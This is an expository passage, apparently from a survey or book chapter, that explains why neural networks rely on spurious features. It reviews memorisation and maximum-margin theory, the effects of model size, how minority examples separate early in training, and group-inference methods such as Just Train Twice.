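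Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), uses projected gradient descent over several rounds of training to force networks away from the dominant directions and towards features they would otherwise neglect. In one test, Yunis tried to decode the content of CIFAR photographs from the networks' middle layers. Decoding worked substantially better for networks from later rounds than for those from early rounds, as one would expect if the later networks had been pushed to learn the more complex feature.

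Yunis claims success against spurious correlations only in simple settings. When he combined several of the networks and tested how well their representations transferred to different image data, they did no better than as many ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights. Networks penalised for representing examples in similar ways did better than ordinary networks in that test, but he found no version of the penalty that helped with language modelling.

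## Why larger models can rely more on spurious features

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that making a network larger can lower its accuracy on the worst group, even though average test accuracy usually improves with size, well past the point where the network fits every training example. A larger network can represent any function that a smaller one of the same design can, so extra size should not make the core feature harder to use. Whether worst-group accuracy falls depends on the training procedure and the data, and several later studies found that size made no difference or helped.

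### Worst-group error at different sizes

The main experiments used a reweighted loss, which weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so every group contributes equally. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Reweighting requires a group label for every training image.

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-10 and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used a *random-feature model*, which passes the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 through a layer of ReLU units with fixed random weights. They trained only a linear classifier on top of these units and varied the model's size by changing the number of units from 1 to 10,000.

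On both CelebA and Waterbirds, the model with the lowest worst-group test error was too small to fit its training set. On CelebA, this was the smallest network, with a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test images. As the network's width grew, training error fell to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best model had 90 random units, with a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% on test images. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

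| Worst-group test error | CelebA, best small model | CelebA, models with zero training error | Waterbirds, best small model | Waterbirds, models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority groups upweighted | 25.6% | over 60% | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Ordinary training | over 50% | over 50% | about 44% | about 44% |

Without upweighting, models of every size performed poorly on the worst group. Increasing model size therefore did harm only by cancelling the benefit of upweighting. The large models correctly classified every training image of blond men and of waterbirds on land, but had their highest test error on those groups.

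### What the data must look like

To find out which properties of the data cause this, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples. Each example contains 100 core numbers, which have a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the label, and 100 spurious numbers, which have a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the spurious attribute. The core numbers have a variance of 100 and the spurious numbers a variance of 1. The spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of examples.

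Random-feature models trained on the reweighted loss showed the same pattern as on the photographs. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

Increasing model size also stopped hurting performance when the groups were equally common. It hurt only when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious features were no noisier than the core ones. Reducing the noise in the spurious features had little effect on the small models.

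### Counting the memorised examples

These two conditions suggest an explanation based on memorisation. A model with zero training error has to fit even the examples on which its features give the wrong answer, and it can do so only by using the noise in those examples.

In the artificial dataset, a model could average the 100 core numbers. This average is centred on the label with a standard deviation of 1, so it has the wrong sign in 15.9% of examples, or about 476 out of 3,000. The average of the spurious numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign almost always matches the attribute. But the attribute disagrees with the label in 300 examples, which a model relying on it would have to memorise.

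| Training set | Memorised when using the spurious feature | Memorised when using the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, 10% in minority groups | 300 | 476 |
| 3,000 examples, all groups equal | 1,500 | 476 |
| 600 examples, all groups equal | 300 | 95 |

Sagawa and colleagues propose that, among the models that fit the training data, training tends towards those that memorise the fewest examples. Using the spurious feature leaves fewer examples to memorise in the original dataset, but using the core feature leaves fewer when the groups are equal in size. The two features would leave the same number to memorise if 15.9% of the examples were in minority groups, a correlation strength of about 84%.

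### Least norm and maximum margin

They justify this idea in a linear model, where memorisation has an exact meaning. Each example has one core number, one spurious number and N noise numbers. However large N is, the squares of the noise numbers add up to about the same total, σ². When N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding α times one example's noise vector to the model's weights then changes that example's score by about α × σ² and hardly changes the scores of other examples, including new ones. A model memorises an example if its weights contain a large enough multiple of that example's noise vector.

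With this much noise available, many settings of the weights classify every training example correctly. As in the theorem by Morwani and colleagues, gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) approaches the *maximum-margin* solution. The *margin* is the lowest score in favour of the correct label on any training example. Margins are comparable only between weights of the same *norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), so the maximum-margin solution is the one with the largest margin among weights of norm 1.

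An equivalent description is the *least-norm* solution, which has the smallest norm among all weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Weights of norm 1 with a margin of 0.25 have to be scaled up to norm 4 for every score to reach at least 1, but only to norm 2 if the margin is 0.5.

Memorising an example adds to the norm. Suppose the core and spurious features together give an example a score of *m* in favour of the correct label, with *m* less than 1. Its noise then has to supply the missing 1 − m. This takes a multiple of (1 − m)/σ² and adds (1 − m)²/σ² to the squared norm. Since the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, these costs add up across examples. Sagawa and colleagues prove two bounds on the total:

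some model that uses the spurious feature and not the core one: squared norm ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ × n_min/σ²

every model that uses the core feature and not the spurious one: squared norm ≥ γ₃ × n/σ²

Here *n*_min is the number of minority examples, *n* is the total number of examples, and the γs are constants. The first bound grows only with *n*_min, because the spurious feature is enough to classify the majority. The second grows with *n*, because the noisy core feature is wrong for a fixed share of every group. If the minority is small enough, the least-norm solution cannot use only the core feature.

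The cost formula also accounts for examples that are classified correctly but by too small a margin, which the simple count ignores. In the artificial dataset with 10% minority examples, the minimum cost is about 1,100/σ² for a model using only the spurious feature and about 1,390/σ² for one using only the core feature. The spurious feature still has the lower cost, but the gap is proportionally smaller than in the simple count (300 against 476).

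The main theorem covers models that mix the two features. It assumes that

- the majority groups make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and the minority groups contain at least 100 examples;
- the core number has a variance of at least 1;
- the spurious number has a variance of at most 1/(16 × log(100 × n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
- σ² is at most n_maj/600².

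Under these conditions, once N is large enough, the maximum-margin model almost certainly has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. By comparison, a model with no noise numbers, trained on the reweighted loss with unlimited data, has a worst-group error below a quarter when the majority share and core variance are the smallest the theorem allows and the spurious number is free of noise.

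The theorem's conditions are extreme. A hundred minority examples require at least 200,000 majority examples, and the variance of the spurious number can then be no more than about 0.004. The simulations had the same problem at a correlation strength of 90%, so the theorem confirms the mechanism but does not show when the problem begins.

### Why upweighting stops working

The maximum-margin solution is the same with and without group weights. For an example with a high score *m* in favour of its label, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by a weight *q* gives

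q × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log q))

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the example's score by log q. For a weight of 62, this is about 4.1. Early in training, when scores are around 1 or 2, a shift of 4.1 makes a large difference. But once the model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making all its weights larger. The scores then grow without limit, and a fixed shift of 4.1 matters less and less.

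A small model never reaches that stage because it keeps misclassifying some examples. It therefore cannot reduce the loss just by enlarging its weights, and the group weights continue to affect which examples it gets wrong.

A strong penalty on large weights can restore the effect of upweighting, because it stops the scores from growing. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on the CelebA networks from 0.0001 to 0.1, the large models no longer reached zero training error, and their worst-group test error fell considerably. With the strong penalty, a small model was still best on CelebA and the artificial data, but larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds. Ordinary training, without upweighting, still had high worst-group error on all three datasets.

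### Discarding majority examples

Removing majority examples does change the maximum-margin solution. In *subsampling*, researchers keep every example from the smallest group, draw the same number at random from each other group, and train on the result as usual. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 3.4% of the training set on CelebA.

The last row of the memorisation table shows why this can work. Subsampling the artificial dataset leaves 600 examples, half of them in minority groups. A model that uses the spurious feature still has to memorise 300 examples, but one that uses the core feature now has to memorise only about 95.

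With subsampling, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. A large network trained on the subsampled CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with upweighting. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

Both averages are far above the 4.6% that the largest network reached with ordinary training. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that if one model has the lowest possible average error, any model with different group errors must do worse on at least one group. So if the original model was the best on average, lowering the error for blond men must raise it for some other group.

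Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain the benefit of subsampling differently. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the outermost examples of each class, and larger samples contain more extreme ones. The largest of 3,498 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.3 for the largest of 56. If two classes of these sizes lie along a line, the boundary falls halfway between their outermost points, about 0.6 standard deviations too close to the smaller class. Subsampling the larger class to match the smaller one removes this shift on average.

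When the groups, rather than the classes, are unequal in size, the boundary tilts and the error on the minority groups increases. The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. If the examples are spread evenly over a fixed range, large and small samples reach almost the same extremes, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling then has no reliable benefit.

### A core feature that never fails

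In the artificial data, the core feature was so noisy that using it required a lot of memorisation. But a bird's shape predicts its class almost perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore asked whether a maximum-margin classifier would rely on a spurious feature even if the core feature predicted the class perfectly and had a linear boundary.

In the simplest case, each feature is exactly +1 or −1, as in the two-feature model with equal magnitudes, and the training examples fall on the four corners of a square. The maximum-margin boundary then runs straight between the classes and does not depend on the spurious feature. This holds at any correlation strength below 100%, because the margin depends on where the points are, not on how many examples share each point.

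Real core features vary within each class. Nagarajan and colleagues trained maximum-margin classifiers on MNIST digits passed through random ReLU units and found that the norm needed to fit the digits grew with the number of training images. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more unusual images. Using core features to fit the small minority therefore takes a much smaller norm than using them to fit the whole dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference *geometric skew*.

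A classifier can take advantage of the skew by using the spurious feature for most of the majority and fitting only the minority through the core feature. Let *r* be the norm needed to fit the minority from the core feature alone, divided by the norm needed to fit the whole dataset that way. If the spurious feature is +1 or −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the spurious feature ≤ 1/r − 1

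If r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Switching the background to the wrong type then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, so an example that had a score of 1 is misclassified. If r = 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25. The lower bound is uninformative once r exceeds 0.25.

As the correlation strength approaches 100%, the minority shrinks, *r* falls towards zero and the weight on the spurious feature grows. In the MNIST experiment, accuracy on images with the correlation reversed fell steadily as the training correlation increased. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with an added coloured line lost roughly ten percentage points of accuracy or more when the link between colour and class changed. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this loss to the same kind of skew.

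Because of geometric skew, the least-norm argument also applies to datasets like Waterbirds, where the core feature is reliable. The argument does not imply that reliance on the spurious feature keeps rising with model size. The theorem compares two norms for a model that already fits the training data, and model size is not a variable in it.

### Model size in ordinary training

Most networks train without group labels, so the results on upweighted losses apply to them only indirectly. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary training on a wider range of networks in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several families of image networks and of BERT, an early language model, with and without pretraining. They used Waterbirds, two tasks from CelebA, and MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which "never" and "nobody" indicate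 a contradiction.

Larger models did about as well as smaller ones on the worst group, or better. Among pretrained networks, worst-group error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a ResNet-18. Size made little difference on the CelebA tasks. Networks trained from random weights did neither better nor worse as size increased.

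This is compatible with the results from 2020, which also showed no harm from using larger networks in ordinary training. The improvement in pretrained networks is harder to interpret, because larger networks may have learned more from pretraining, for example about the birds in ImageNet. These networks are much smaller than current models.

The effect of model size may depend on how well the core feature predicts the label. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained small networks on two kinds of artificial data. When the core feature predicted every label but had a complicated boundary, larger networks relied less on the spurious feature, presumably because the smaller ones could not represent the boundary well. When the classes overlapped, so that no boundary based on the core feature could classify every example correctly, larger networks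 relied more on the spurious feature, especially if few examples broke the correlation.

The memorisation account predicts the second result, since overlapping classes leave many examples to memorise. The first result shows that a small model is also at a disadvantage when the core feature is complex. In both experiments, Sreekumar and Boddeti put examples with the correlation and examples without it in separate training batches, so the comparison was not made under fully ordinary training conditions.

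Theoretical results also depend on their assumptions. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) prove in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* that adding parameters always improves predictions for the minority in one random-feature model. In their setting, inputs relate to outputs differently in the two groups, whereas in the artificial data from 2020 the core feature relates to the label in the same way everywhere.

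### Correcting a large model afterwards

A large model with a high worst-group error may still have learned the features it needs to lower that error. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, tested two corrections that leave most of the trained network unchanged. One retrains the last layer, and the other uses a different decision threshold for each value of the spurious attribute.

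The second correction works because the logits of different groups are shifted relative to one another. Suppose a lake in the background adds 2 to the logit for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 2. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 for photographs with water in the background, and to −2 for those with land, cancels the shift. Menon and colleagues propose choosing the thresholds on a validation set. The drawback is that someone has to know the background of each new photograph before the model can classify it.

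With such corrections, larger models could do better on the worst group as well as on average, so extra size probably does not generally prevent a network from learning the core feature. But both corrections depend on group information, which ordinary training does not have.

### Overparameterisation as a hidden penalty

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found that having many parameters can increase reliance on a spurious feature even in ordinary training. They studied regression, where the model predicts a number, and measured reliance by shuffling the core feature across examples and checking whether the output still varied with the original label.

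In the linear model, the label depends only on the core feature, plus noise. With more examples than input dimensions and no penalty on large weights, the fitted model does not rely on the spurious feature on average. Adding a penalty makes the model rely on the spurious feature, because spreading the prediction over two correlated features requires smaller weights than putting it all on one.

Suppose a model has unlimited data and two features, one core and one spurious, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Without a penalty on the weights, the spurious feature's weight is 0. It rises to 0.23 with a penalty of 0.1 and peaks at about 0.31 with a penalty near 0.44. With a penalty of 10, it falls back to 0.07 because the penalty then shrinks all the weights.

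Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, when the data has many more examples than inputs, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature is still increasing. Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data therefore selects a model that uses this feature to some extent.

They then show that a random-feature model with far more units than training examples makes almost the same predictions as a linear model with a penalty of

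(2d/n) × (nonlinear part / linear part) + (2d/p) × (λ / linear part)

The core and spurious features each have *d* numbers, *n* is the number of examples, *p* is the number of random units and λ is the penalty the researchers set. The linear and nonlinear parts measure how much of the units' response is linear and how much is nonlinear. The first term remains even when λ = 0. For one common type of unit, the ratio of the nonlinear to the linear part is about 0.1, so with d = 400 and n = 2,000 the hidden penalty is about 0.04. With units closer to linear, the hidden penalty was about a tenth as large and the model relied very little on the spurious feature.

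This hidden penalty is closely related to memorisation. In the proof, the nonlinear part of the units increases each example's similarity to itself but not to any other example. A separate noise vector for each example would have the same effect.

The first term of the formula does not contain *p*, and the second shrinks as *p* grows, so the formula does not imply that reliance rises indefinitely with size. The result compares a plain linear model with a very wide nonlinear one, not a wide model with an even wider one. It is also compatible with the benefit of strong penalties on CelebA, because those networks trained on an upweighted loss, where the penalty kept the group weights effective.

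### How memorisation and simplicity bias fit together

In the artificial data from 2020, the core and spurious features each consist of 100 numbers whose averages differ between classes, and one linear boundary is enough to classify with either feature. The two features are equally simple if simplicity means few linear pieces, low degree or low moment order. But the noise-to-signal ratio is 10 for each core number and 1 for each spurious number, so the spurious feature is simpler if simplicity means low noise. Part of the difference between the two accounts therefore comes from how they define simplicity.

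The least-norm argument describes the solution that training eventually approaches, and would hold even if training reached it in a single step. But the kind of simplicity bias that matters for early detection concerns which feature a network learns first.

Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each image in a set, one in which an added spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then copied the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact copies do not change the maximum-margin solution, and a network that has memorised an image has also memorised its copies. But networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set, for both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, so the difference must have come from the course of training.

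They also prove that the unlearning described earlier can be slow in a linear model. When the maximum-margin solution ignores the spurious feature, that feature's contribution relative to the core feature shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of training steps. Halving the relative contribution that remains at step 10,000 would take until roughly step 100 million. A network can therefore finish training while still using a spurious feature that the maximum-margin solution ignores.

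The two mechanisms can also act in sequence. In the earlier linear model, a feature of magnitude *b* that appears in a share *q* of the images initially grows at the rate q·b². The noise in a single photograph is a feature with q = 1/n, or 1/4,795 on Waterbirds. It would need a squared magnitude 4,795 times as large to grow as fast as a feature present in every photograph. The background is common to thousands of photographs, so the network will usually learn it long before it can memorise individual birds.

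After that, learning the core feature depends heavily on the minority examples. A small network has little capacity to memorise them, so they continue to strengthen the core feature. A large network can fit each one using noise specific to that example, which then stops influencing the weights that detect the bird.

This sequence is inferred from separate experiments, but it fits the ResNet-50 from 2019 that correctly classified all 56 waterbirds on land in training but only 60% of new ones. Once a network has memorised the minority examples, its training accuracy is perfect in every group, so its predictions on the training images can't be used to identify which images break the correlation.

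## Why majority and minority examples separate early

A network's outputs can reveal which examples are in the minority before the network has memorised them. Yang and colleagues prove that, within each class, a two-layer network's output moves towards the correct label faster on majority examples than on minority ones. The gap depends on how unevenly the classes share the spurious feature.

### The data and the network

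In their model, each input is a sum of three vectors:

x = v_c + v_s + ξ

Every example of class *c* contains the core vector v_c. The spurious vector v_s comes from a set that both classes share, and ξ is normally distributed noise, independent for each example. The core and spurious vectors are all perpendicular to one another. A version of Waterbirds would have one core vector for waterbirds, one for landbirds, and one spurious vector for each kind of background.

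The network has *m* hidden neurons and takes inputs of *d* numbers:

f(x) = (1/√m) × Σ z_r × φ(w_r · x / √d)

Here w_r holds the incoming weights of neuron *r*, z_r is its outgoing weight, and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The labels are +1 and −1, the loss is the squared error, and each step of gradient descent uses the whole training set. The neurons start in pairs with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so the network initially outputs zero for every input.

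### The first steps of training

The proof relies on the result by Hu and colleagues that such a network behaves almost like a linear model early in training. While the output is close to zero, the error on each example is nearly equal to its label. Each step therefore adds nearly the same amount to the linear model's weights, proportional to the sum over all examples of the input times its label.

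The core vector of class *c* appears in this sum n_c times, once for each example of the class, and always with the same sign. A spurious vector appears with a plus sign in one class and a minus sign in the other, so only the difference between the two counts remains. After *t* steps, apart from small error terms, the contributions to the output are

core: f(v_c) = A × c × ‖v_c‖² × n_c / n

spurious: f(v_s) = A × c × ‖v_s‖² × (n_c,s − n_c′,s) / n

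where A = 2ηζ²t/d. In the second line, n_c,s is the number of examples of class *c* with spurious feature *s*, and n_c′,s is the number in the other class. ζ is the average slope of φ at the start, which is 1/2 for ReLU. The length ‖v_s‖ is squared for the same reason as the brightness of the corner pixel.

This is Theorem 4.1 of the paper. A background that is equally common in both classes contributes nothing, however vivid it is. In Waterbirds, 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds appear on land, a difference of 3,442, while the difference for water is 873. If the two background vectors had the same length, the network would at first learn the land background about four times as fast as the water one.

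### From features to groups

In the linear approximation, the output on an example is the sum of the contributions of its parts. Suppose every majority group has at least *K* examples and every minority group at most *k*. In the class labelled +1, Corollary 4.2 then gives

majority: f(x) ≥ A × [‖v_s‖² × (K − k)/n + noise] + ρ

minority: f(x) ≤ A × [−‖v_s‖² × (K − k)/n + noise] + ρ

again leaving out small error terms. The minority here consists of examples whose spurious feature is typical of the other class. The term ρ includes the core contribution and is the same for every example in the class, so it drops out of the comparison. In the other class, the signs are reversed.

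The minority outputs lag behind the majority outputs if the core feature contributes more than the spurious feature, and move in the wrong direction if it contributes less. Suppose two classes each have 475 majority and 25 minority examples, and every feature has length 1. In units of A, the core feature contributes 0.5 to the rate at which each output moves towards its label, and the spurious feature contributes 0.45 for majority examples and −0.45 for minority examples. The majority outputs therefore move towards their label at a rate of 0.95 and the minority outputs at 0.05. If the squared length of the spurious features doubles, the rates become 1.4 and −0.4, so the minority outputs move towards the wrong label.

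In Yang and colleagues' formula, the majority and minority groups within a class separate in this phase whether or not the spurious feature has a higher magnitude than the core feature. The relative magnitude of the two features determines which one dominates the output. Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that separation requires the spurious feature to have the higher magnitude.

The comparison does have to stay within one class. For Waterbirds, with features of length 1 and waterbirds labelled +1, the contributions in units of A are:

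| Group | Bird | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.23 | −0.72 | −0.49 |
| Landbird on water | −0.77 | 0.18 | −0.59 |
| Landbird on land | −0.77 | −0.72 | −1.49 |

The majority and minority groups are 0.90 apart within each class, but the two minority groups are only 0.10 apart, so grouping all the images by output alone would mix waterbirds on land with landbirds on water. The table also omits a shift towards "landbird" that all four groups share. This shift comes from the unequal class sizes and can be large, so an early error may show only that an image belongs to the rarer class.

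### How the gap compares with the noise

Two groups are easy to tell apart only if the gap between their average outputs is large compared with the variation within each group. In units of A, the gap is 2 × ‖v_s‖² × (K − k)/n. The table shows this gap for 1,000 examples in two equal classes, with spurious features of length 1 and an illustrative noise standard deviation of 0.1. The last column gives the share of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two averages.

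| Majority and minority in each class | Correlation strength | Gap | Gap in noise spreads | Wrong side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 and 25 | 95% | 0.9 | 9 | under 0.001% |
| 375 and 125 | 75% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 275 and 225 | 55% | 0.1 | 1 | 31% |

The threshold would almost certainly sort every example correctly at a correlation strength of 95%, but at 55% it would misplace about 85 majority and 69 minority examples in each class.

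The noise spread actually changes with the split. Noise along a core vector affects the output in proportion to n_c/n, which is the same in all three rows. Noise along a spurious vector affects it in proportion to (K − k)/n, so it shrinks along with the gap. The table is therefore exact if only the core features are noisy. If only the spurious features were noisy, the gap between the groups would be the same number of spreads in all three rows, and a weaker correlation would not make the groups harder to separate until the error terms in the theorem became important.

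Larger features make majority and minority examples easier to separate, because doubling the length of every feature quadruples the gap but only doubles the noise spread. Training longer within this first phase does not help, because the gap and the noise both grow in proportion to *t* and their ratio stays the same.

### When the linear model has converged

The first phase lasts for a number of steps proportional to √(d^(1−ε)/η), where ε is a constant between 0 and 1/4. The second phase comes after a number of steps proportional to (d log d)/η, when the linear model has converged and the network is about to learn nonlinear functions. The theorems do not give the constants of proportionality. If both were 1, with d = 10,000, η = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first phase would end after 63 steps and the second would come after about 92,000. With the 475/25 split and ReLU units, the average majority output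 after 63 steps would be about 0.003, compared with a target of 1. Majority and minority examples therefore separate while the differences between their outputs are still small, long before the predictions are confident.

Once the linear model has converged, noise largely determines which feature it uses. Let R_c and R_s be the noise-to-signal ratios of the core and spurious features. If the classes are balanced and the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, Theorem 4.3 limits the core feature's contribution on majority examples:

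|f(v_c)| ≤ √2 × R_s / R_c + small error terms

A linear model that uses only the spurious features fits every majority label, and noise adds R_s² to its loss. The best linear model cannot have a higher loss than this model. If the best model gives the core feature a contribution of *a*, noise along that core vector alone adds a²R_c²/2 to its loss. This term cannot exceed R_s², so *a* is at most √2 × R_s/R_c.

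With R_s = 0.1 and R_c = 0.5, the limit is 0.28. The bound is loose, since minimising the loss directly gives a core contribution of 0.04 and a spurious contribution of 0.94. Once R_s exceeds about 0.71 × R_c, the limit is above 1 and rules out very little.

The assumption of a vanishing minority matters more than the bound might suggest. Keeping the same noise-to-signal ratios but including minority examples in the loss changes the best linear model considerably:

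| Minority share | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Majority output | Minority output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.98 | −0.91 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.92 | −0.33 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

With a 5% minority, the core feature contributes seven or eight times as much as in the limiting case. The model still gets the typical minority example wrong, so the groups remain far apart. With a 25% minority, it gets the typical example in each group right, but the minority outputs are still lower.

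In this example, the groups are easier to separate in the second phase. With features of length 1 and a 5% minority, the gap between the groups is about 2.5 noise spreads in the first phase and 5.6 once the linear model has converged. The model initially uses the noisy core feature because it is common, then reduces that feature's weight. Waiting too long risks letting the network memorise the minority examples.

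### What the proofs assume

- The core and spurious vectors are perpendicular, and the noise is normally distributed.
- All inputs have nearly the same length, and any two are nearly perpendicular.
- The number of examples and the number of hidden neurons are both at least d^(1+ε), so that the network stays close to a linear model early in training.

The two theorems also assume that the linear approximation holds even when the input is a single feature on its own, such as a colour without a digit. Yang and colleagues check this assumption in an experiment but do not prove it. The theorem by Hu and colleagues does not guarantee it, because a lone feature is very different from a training example. The corollary about groups does not need the assumption, since it concerns only whole training examples.

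The conditions on the inputs require each input to have a squared length of about *d* and the squared length of any feature that many examples share to stay below a fixed constant. As *d* grows, these features become a tiny part of each input, whereas the background fills most of a Waterbirds photograph. Waterbirds also has far too few examples. Its training set has 4,795 images, while each image a ResNet-50 takes usually consists of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours).

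The corollary also allows a small share of exceptions, which could include every example in a rare group. The proof limits the average error of the linear approximation over the whole training set, so it limits exceptions as a share of all examples rather than of each group. If 2% of the Waterbirds training images were exceptions, that would be 96 images, enough to include all 56 waterbirds on land.

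### Colored MNIST and other tests

To illustrate the theory, Yang and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on the five-class version of Colored MNIST. This setup relaxes several of the theory's assumptions. It has more than two classes, the network isn't a two-layer fully connected one, and handwriting doesn't vary like normally distributed noise. The features aren't perpendicular either, because the colours overlap in their red, green and blue components, and two of the five colour codes listed in the paper are almost the same red. The dataset does have far more examples than input dimensions, with 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each.

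Up to epoch 2, the output on majority images in the red class depended almost entirely on colour. The outputs separated majority images from minority images and the minority groups from one another. This makes sense with one logit per class, because a digit in another class's colour raises that class's logit, so different colours move the outputs in different directions.

On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues found that the network's output changed little when they kept only the background of each image, but a lot when they kept only the bird. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also reports that for images of landbirds on land, the logits due to the background settled much faster than those due to the bird. Both results support the predicted learning order, though neither measures the gap between the groups.

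A newer proof avoids the linear approximation of the network. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer ReLU network trained on the logistic loss with a fresh batch of examples at every step. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on the product of the first two entries, and the third entry is the spurious feature.

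After a short initial period, the network's predictions follow the spurious input on nearly all examples. The score for the correct label is then positive on majority examples and negative on minority examples, and roughly equal in size. In the model of Yang and colleagues, the core feature moves both groups towards the correct label. Here the core feature is the product of two inputs, which has no linear part, so it makes almost no difference at first.

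This early result holds for a fixed minority share. The later part of the proof, in which minority accuracy falls to almost zero, requires the share to shrink faster than 1/log *d*. In simulations with larger minority shares, the scores did not stay equal and opposite, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar also caution that learning may not divide neatly into spurious and core phases. Methods that look for minority examples among early errors need to wait at least until the initial period ends, because errors before then may have little to do with the groups.

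### Separable does not mean spurious

These proofs show that examples with a quickly learned feature separate from the rest. The researchers decide which vector counts as spurious when they set up the data, so the proofs do not show that the feature is spurious. Gradient descent responds only to the length of a vector and how often it appears with each label, and neither indicates whether the feature will still predict the label in other data.

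A useful feature that is visible in only some images can produce the same pattern. Suppose a waterbird's bill is visible in 400 of the 500 waterbird images and in none of the 500 landbird images. If the bill is a feature of length 1, the outputs on waterbirds with and without a visible bill differ by 0.4, which is four times the noise spread in the earlier example. This gap is almost as large as the one produced by a background with a correlation strength of 75%.

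Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, found this kind of separation in ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Their theory covers a two-layer convolutional network trained on data with two useful features, a strong one that is missing from some examples and a weaker one that is present in all of them. Early in training, the network learns only the strong feature, and its outputs separate the examples that have it from the rest of their class.

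Nguyen and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for about eight epochs and divided each class into two clusters by the network's outputs. The images it had learned quickly typically showed the whole object, with little background. In the others, which made up about 30% of the dataset, the object was often small or partly outside the frame. They duplicated these harder images and retrained from scratch, which lowered the error on ordinary test images. The clusters were therefore useful for training, even though the feature that separated them was a clear view of the object itself.

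## Finding the examples that break the correlation

Outputs from early in training that separate majority from minority examples can replace missing group labels. Most *group inference* methods first train a *detection model* on the skewed data and use its behaviour to guess which examples belong to the minority. They then train a *final model*, giving those examples more weight.

For its errors to be useful, the detection model must depend on the background enough to misclassify ducks in forests, but it must not have memorised those images yet.

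### Errors of an early-stopped model

The simplest signal is whether the detection model misclassifies an example. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train this model in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs and collect all the training examples it misclassifies into an "error set". They then train the final model with each example in that set repeated many times per epoch.

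"Early" is a loose term here. On Waterbirds, the final model did best when the detection model had trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse after much shorter or longer training.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. One of them, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and its spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. The last two columns give recall and precision for the worst group only. Recall is the share of the group's training examples that are in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that comes from the group.

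| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO, with group labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

On average, the method closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It also lowered average accuracy, for example from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds.

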